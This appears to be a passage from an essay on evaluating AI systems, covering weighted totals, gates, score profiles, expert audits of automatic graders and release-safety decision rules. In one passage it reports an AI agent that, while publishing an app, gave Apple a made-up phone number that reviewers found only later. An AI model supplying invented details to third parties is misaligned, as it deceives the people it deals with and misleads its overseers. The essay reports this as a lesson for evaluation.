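A combined score is still useful to people who need a ranking or a trend. Advanced Placement exams, for example, combine their multiple-choice and written sections into one grade because universities want a single result per student. If the evaluator announces the weights in advance, nobody can choose them afterwards to produce the most flattering score.

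The difficulty is choosing the weights. Weighting each part by its precision makes sense if both parts estimate the same ability. But if the items test knowledge and the projects test whether a system can finish a job, precision doesn't show how much each matters, so someone has to decide what users need.

The stated weights can also mislead readers about how much each part affects the ranking. Suppose the leading systems all score between 90% and 94% on the items. That range is worth only 3.2 points of the total, while a single project is worth 5. The projects would then largely decide the order of these systems despite having only 20% of the weight, and the verdict on one project could outweigh the largest gap between them on the 400 items. Evaluators should check how much each part's scores vary between systems before they set the weights.

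### Gates

A gate prevents a high score on one part from making up for failure on another. Some gates require a submission to pass every condition, as Harvey LAB-AA does for legal work and FrontierCode does for its essential requirements. Others use a program to screen submissions, and experts review only those that pass. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

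Screening can save a lot of expert time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are good, and the program passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Experts then read 270 submissions instead of 1,000 and miss only ten good ones. But those ten are probably the ones that differ most from what the test's designers expected.

A screening gate would keep experts from seeing some good answers that are scored as wrong. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, gives several examples from physics. If a benchmark asks a system to reproduce a published result and the system corrects a mistake in the paper, the scorer will mark its answer wrong because it doesn't match the paper's. If the test designers plant an error in a paper and the system finds a different, genuine error, that counts as a false positive. If a test compares a system's ideas for follow-up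 research with those listed in the paper, an excellent idea that isn't on the list counts as a miss. Abram suggests watching for later papers that pursue the idea, which is slow but sensible.

Requiring a submission to meet every condition causes a different problem, because small grading errors add up. If there are 20 conditions and the grader is right 98% of the time on each, independently, a flawless submission will fail about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). It is better to require only a few conditions, each chosen because failing it makes the rest of the work worthless, as an invented citation does in a legal brief.

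Evaluators can also have experts read a random sample of the rejected work. In the screening example, 10 of the 730 rejects are good, so a sample of 50 has about an even chance of including at least one. Evaluators could easily miss the problem in one round of checking, but probably not in several.

### Separate profiles

The evaluator could instead report the two results without combining them, saying that A got 95% of the items and none of the four projects, while B got 70% of the items and all four projects. Abram favours this for open-ended science, because it is hard, if not impossible, to put a single score on how good a theoretical explanation is. An explanation can be mathematically correct but physically implausible, or novel but vague. The twelve scores of the common task framework also keep different results separate.

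A profile can also show qualities improving at different speeds. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues), the essay that introduced CRUX, reports that AI agents' average accuracy has improved drastically while their reliability has improved much more slowly. A total made up mostly of accuracy scores would hide the slower progress in reliability.

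However, one system seldom leads on every score in a profile. If two equally good systems have twelve independent scores, the chance that one leads on all twelve is 2 × 0.5¹², or 1 in 2,048. With that many scores, most developers can advertise a first place on at least one. A buyer who has to choose will total the scores anyway, perhaps without thinking much about the weights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a compromise in its ARIA programme. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers and arranges the results in a tree, so evaluators can start from the aggregate and then examine its parts. This seems better than reporting only a total, though someone still has to choose how to combine the branches.

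### Experts as auditors

If experts can grade the same outputs as the program, they can measure its error and correct its score. Suppose the program passes 620 of 1,000 outputs, or 62%. Experts then grade a random sample of 50, of which the program passes 31. They accept 26 of those 31 and none of the other 19, so the program passes 5 too many outputs in 50, or 10 percentage points. The corrected rate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

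In general:

corrected rate = program's average on all outputs + average of (expert verdict − program verdict) in the sample

The experts' judgments alone would also have given 52% here (26 of 50), but only because the program's pass rate on the sample happened to match its pass rate on the whole set. Suppose the sample had been easy, and the program had passed 35 outputs, of which the experts accepted 30. The experts' judgments alone would have given 60%. The corrected rate would still be 52%, because the program's verdicts show that the sample was easier than the rest.

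This makes the corrected rate more precise. The standard error from the experts alone is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 50), or 7.1 points. For the corrected rate, what matters is how much the differences between expert and program vary. The difference is −1 for five outputs and 0 for the other 45, which gives a variance of 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The program's own verdicts have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356, so:

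standard error = √(0.09 ÷ 50 + 0.2356 ÷ 1,000) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

Experts working alone would need to grade about 120 outputs to do as well. (The 4.5 points apply if the 1,000 outputs stand for a larger class of work. For the acceptance rate of just these 1,000, the standard error is about 4.2.)

Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1970s and call it the difference estimator. Machine-learning researchers developed it from 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical. Its main advantage is that the corrected rate is right on average however bad the program is, as long as the sample is random.

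A bad scoring program makes the method less useful. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the method saves a fraction of expert gradings roughly equal to R², the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the automatic score explains. A correlation of 0.7 therefore saves about half the gradings. The paper's formulas became noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 gradings, so they are little help to an evaluator with four projects.

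AI graders can fall well short of a correlation of 0.7. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If wins and errors are evenly balanced, that is a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of only 13%. The simple difference estimator would then be less precise than the human votes alone, because the differences would have a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the votes. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the AI grader's contribution by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the grader predicts human votes poorly.

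### A simpler way to draw the sample

Evaluators can get most of the benefit without a correction formula if they sort the outputs by automatic score before drawing the sample. In the example, the experts would grade 31 of the 620 passes and 19 of the 380 failures. If they accept 26 of the 31 passes (84%) and none of the failures, the estimate is 0.62 × 84% + 0.38 × 0% = 52%. The standard error for these 1,000 outputs is about 4.1 points, slightly lower than the difference estimator's.

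Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on existing human judgements, including judgements of 19 question-answering systems. They hid the judgements and revealed only the ones each method selected. After they grouped the outputs into ten bands by automatic score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests. They recommend starting with proportional samples from each band.

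It is less clear whether experts should grade more of the outputs that are hard for the program to grade. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends more human ratings for kinds of work where an AI grader predicts human ratings poorly. Liu and colleagues found that sampling unevenly improved the estimate considerably on some datasets but made it worse when the program was confident about outputs on which human verdicts varied. The 19 failures in the example show the risk of having experts check only the passes, which would miss any acceptable outputs among the failures. Although the experts accepted none of the 19, the true acceptance rate among failures could be as high as about 15%, which would add more than 5 points to the total.

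The sample also has to be random. Human reviewers naturally want to look at suspicious outputs, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates this as a realistic way for an evaluation to go wrong. If experts pick 50 suspicious-looking passes and reject 20 of them (40%), subtracting 40 points from the program's 62% would give 22%, which is far too low. Experts should still read suspicious outputs, but the evaluator should report those findings separately from the corrected rate.

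### Auditing more than one system

Mozer warns against using a single correction for different groups. Suppose the program passes 62% of the outputs of both system C and system D, but this overstates C's true rate by 10 points and D's by 2. A pooled correction of 6 points puts both at 56%, although the true rates are 52% and 60%. Grading more outputs doesn't help, because even an exact pooled correction is wrong for both systems. This is a realistic concern, since METR's maintainers found gaps of very different sizes for different models.

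Each system therefore needs its own audit. If each has 50 gradings and a standard error of 4.5 points, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so an evaluator can't be confident about a difference much smaller than 13. Liu and colleagues also found that a method can estimate individual systems more accurately without picking the best one more often.

Ordinary confidence intervals can be unreliable if early verdicts determine which outputs the experts grade next. When Liu and colleagues chose outputs this way for the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for ranking models when earlier votes determine which models are compared next.

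An audit works only when the program and the experts can score the same output. The four projects that A and B attempted have no automatic score to correct, so the evaluator still needs a total, a gate or a profile for them.

### Rotation

Projects can sometimes become automatically scored items, as when CASP's assessors wrote a program to do the inspection they had been doing themselves and moved on to new problems. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggest using messy real-world tests to find out what AI agents still can't do, as a first step towards new benchmarks. Kutz and colleagues plan to give their framework a permanent collection of simple problems and a rotating collection of real data from different fields.

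Rotation gives the evaluator lasting value from the money spent on experts, and programs can score more open-ended work than one might expect. *FrontierCS* has 240 computer science problems with many valid solutions and often no known best one, and a program scores how good each solution is.

When a problem moves from the expert-judged challenges to the benchmarks, only the part that is easy to specify may move. For example, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over to AI the job of writing an article on a dataset. A program could check that the article's numbers match the data, but not that anyone would want to read it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever machines can score. After a few rotations, a suite could consist entirely of the checkable parts of jobs.

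Converted items also become easier targets because, as Kapoor and colleagues write, "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". Before the experts stop judging a problem, the evaluator should compare their verdicts with the program's on submissions that nobody used when writing the program. Afterwards, experts should occasionally audit a sample.

### Judged tests or automatic ones?

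Evaluators disagree about how far to move towards expert judgement. Epoch AI wants existing professions to judge AI systems' work. It accepts that such tests would be messier, but expects them to be more informative in many ways.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what systems can do. For example, an agent that could do a task may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it. In a messy real-world test, a person can step in and let the agent continue.

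Their first experiment also shows that a simple pass mark can miss problems. They asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It produced a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A program that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success. But the agent had lost track of login details it already had and needed help. It had also given Apple a made-up phone number, which the researchers discovered only in a later round of review.

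The case for automatic tests is that other people can repeat them. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts judged AI systems on executive decisions, defends human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks. But it also says that another panel would give different numbers, and that newer models can't feasibly be added without redoing the whole study, because the experts are no longer available to the organisers. Kapoor and colleagues likewise accept that their kind of test is not useful for comparing agents' accuracy, since the difference between two runs of the same agent may be larger than the difference between two agents.

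NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* argues that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. In Kutz and colleagues' framework, entrants must also share the code behind their scores so that others can reproduce them. Abram still wants results to be automatically checkable, at least in principle, despite the examples of correct answers marked wrong.

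The two sides are closer than this suggests. Epoch AI also defends problems that a program can check, and points out that reasoning benchmarks can help explain why an AI system fails at a whole job. Kapoor and colleagues call the two kinds of test complementary.

The argument from repeatability seems right when the aim is to compare many systems over several years. I put less weight on the claim that automatic tests are more open to outside checking. Anyone can read First Proof's problems, proofs and referee reports, but outsiders couldn't look for the errors in FrontierMath's private problems. A judged test with published outputs can be more open than an automatic test with a secret answer key, although only people who know the subject can check the outputs.

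### Matching the method to the purpose

To track progress, an evaluator needs results that stay comparable from year to year. A weighted total is reasonable here if the weights don't change, and an audit in each round will show whether the automatic scores have drifted away from expert opinion. Changes in the panel can also shift the expert scores. To detect this with little extra work, the evaluator can keep last year's outputs and mix some of them, unlabelled, with the new ones. If the new panel scores the old outputs 8 points lower than the previous panel did, it is probably stricter, and the evaluator can adjust for that.

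A company choosing a product is better off with a profile, because its needs may differ from those of other buyers. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out unqualified ones, so they could reasonably buy different products. A company can set a gate for each essential requirement, then compare the remaining products on the scores that matter to it.

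Buyers can get some outside help with the automatic part. Under a program announced in July 2026, NIST tests models on hidden datasets with common metrics (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Organisations can contribute their own data and learn how leading models perform on it.

When deciding whether a system is safe to release, missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the automatic part and the experts each detect 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

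| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous systems stopped | Harmless systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic part raises the alarm | 80% | 10% |
| Either part raises the alarm | 96% | 19% |
| Both parts raise the alarm | 64% | 1% |

If the danger is serious, the second rule is the best of the three, and the evaluator can investigate the extra false alarms. Averaging the results of the two parts would be a mistake, because a reassuring benchmark score could cancel out an expert's discovery that the system can do something dangerous.

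Kapoor and colleagues point out that early warnings depend on what a system can do at its best, with enough resources and help getting past incidental obstacles. One clear success at a dangerous task is therefore strong evidence that the system can do it, even if it failed many other attempts. A few failures are much weaker evidence of safety, because a system that fails four out of four attempts could still have a success rate of about 50%.

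Government evaluators now take part in some of this testing. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let NIST's AI centre assess models before their public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do, but this access doesn't by itself give evaluators the power to stop a release.

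The centre also wants tests that developers haven't seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated questions about chemistry that could have harmful uses. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built DualChem, argues that governments need their own hidden tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. His company has an interest in saying so, but the history of public benchmarks supports his claim.

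### Who chooses the judges, and what to publish

Developers shouldn't choose the people who judge their systems. Even if every available panel is honest, a developer who could try three panels of equal strictness and report the best result would gain about 0.85 standard errors on average. With 50 expert gradings and a standard error of 7.1 points, that would add about 6 points to the score without any improvement in the system. The organiser should write down what qualifies someone to judge, exclude people with a stake in the result, and draw the panel at random from those who remain. In an audit, the organiser should also draw the sample only after the developer has handed over all the outputs, so that nobody can improve the ones the experts will see.

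Before the test, the evaluator should publish the test's purpose, the weights, any gates and the rule for choosing judges. Afterwards, the evaluator should report the result of each part, even if the headline is a total. An audited score should include the program's original rate, the correction, the standard error and an explanation of how the evaluator drew the sample. The evaluator should also publish the individual verdicts and the names of those who paid for the test.

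For long projects, Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost and exactly when, why and how people helped the system. They want evaluators to release the logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than one team can read thoroughly. Other researchers may notice something the evaluators missed, such as a made-up phone number.

Evaluators can't always publish everything, because they may need to reuse the questions, and the details of a dangerous-capability test could help someone misuse the system. They can still publish the rules and the overall results, and let a reviewer with no ties to the developer inspect the questions, outputs and verdicts in private.
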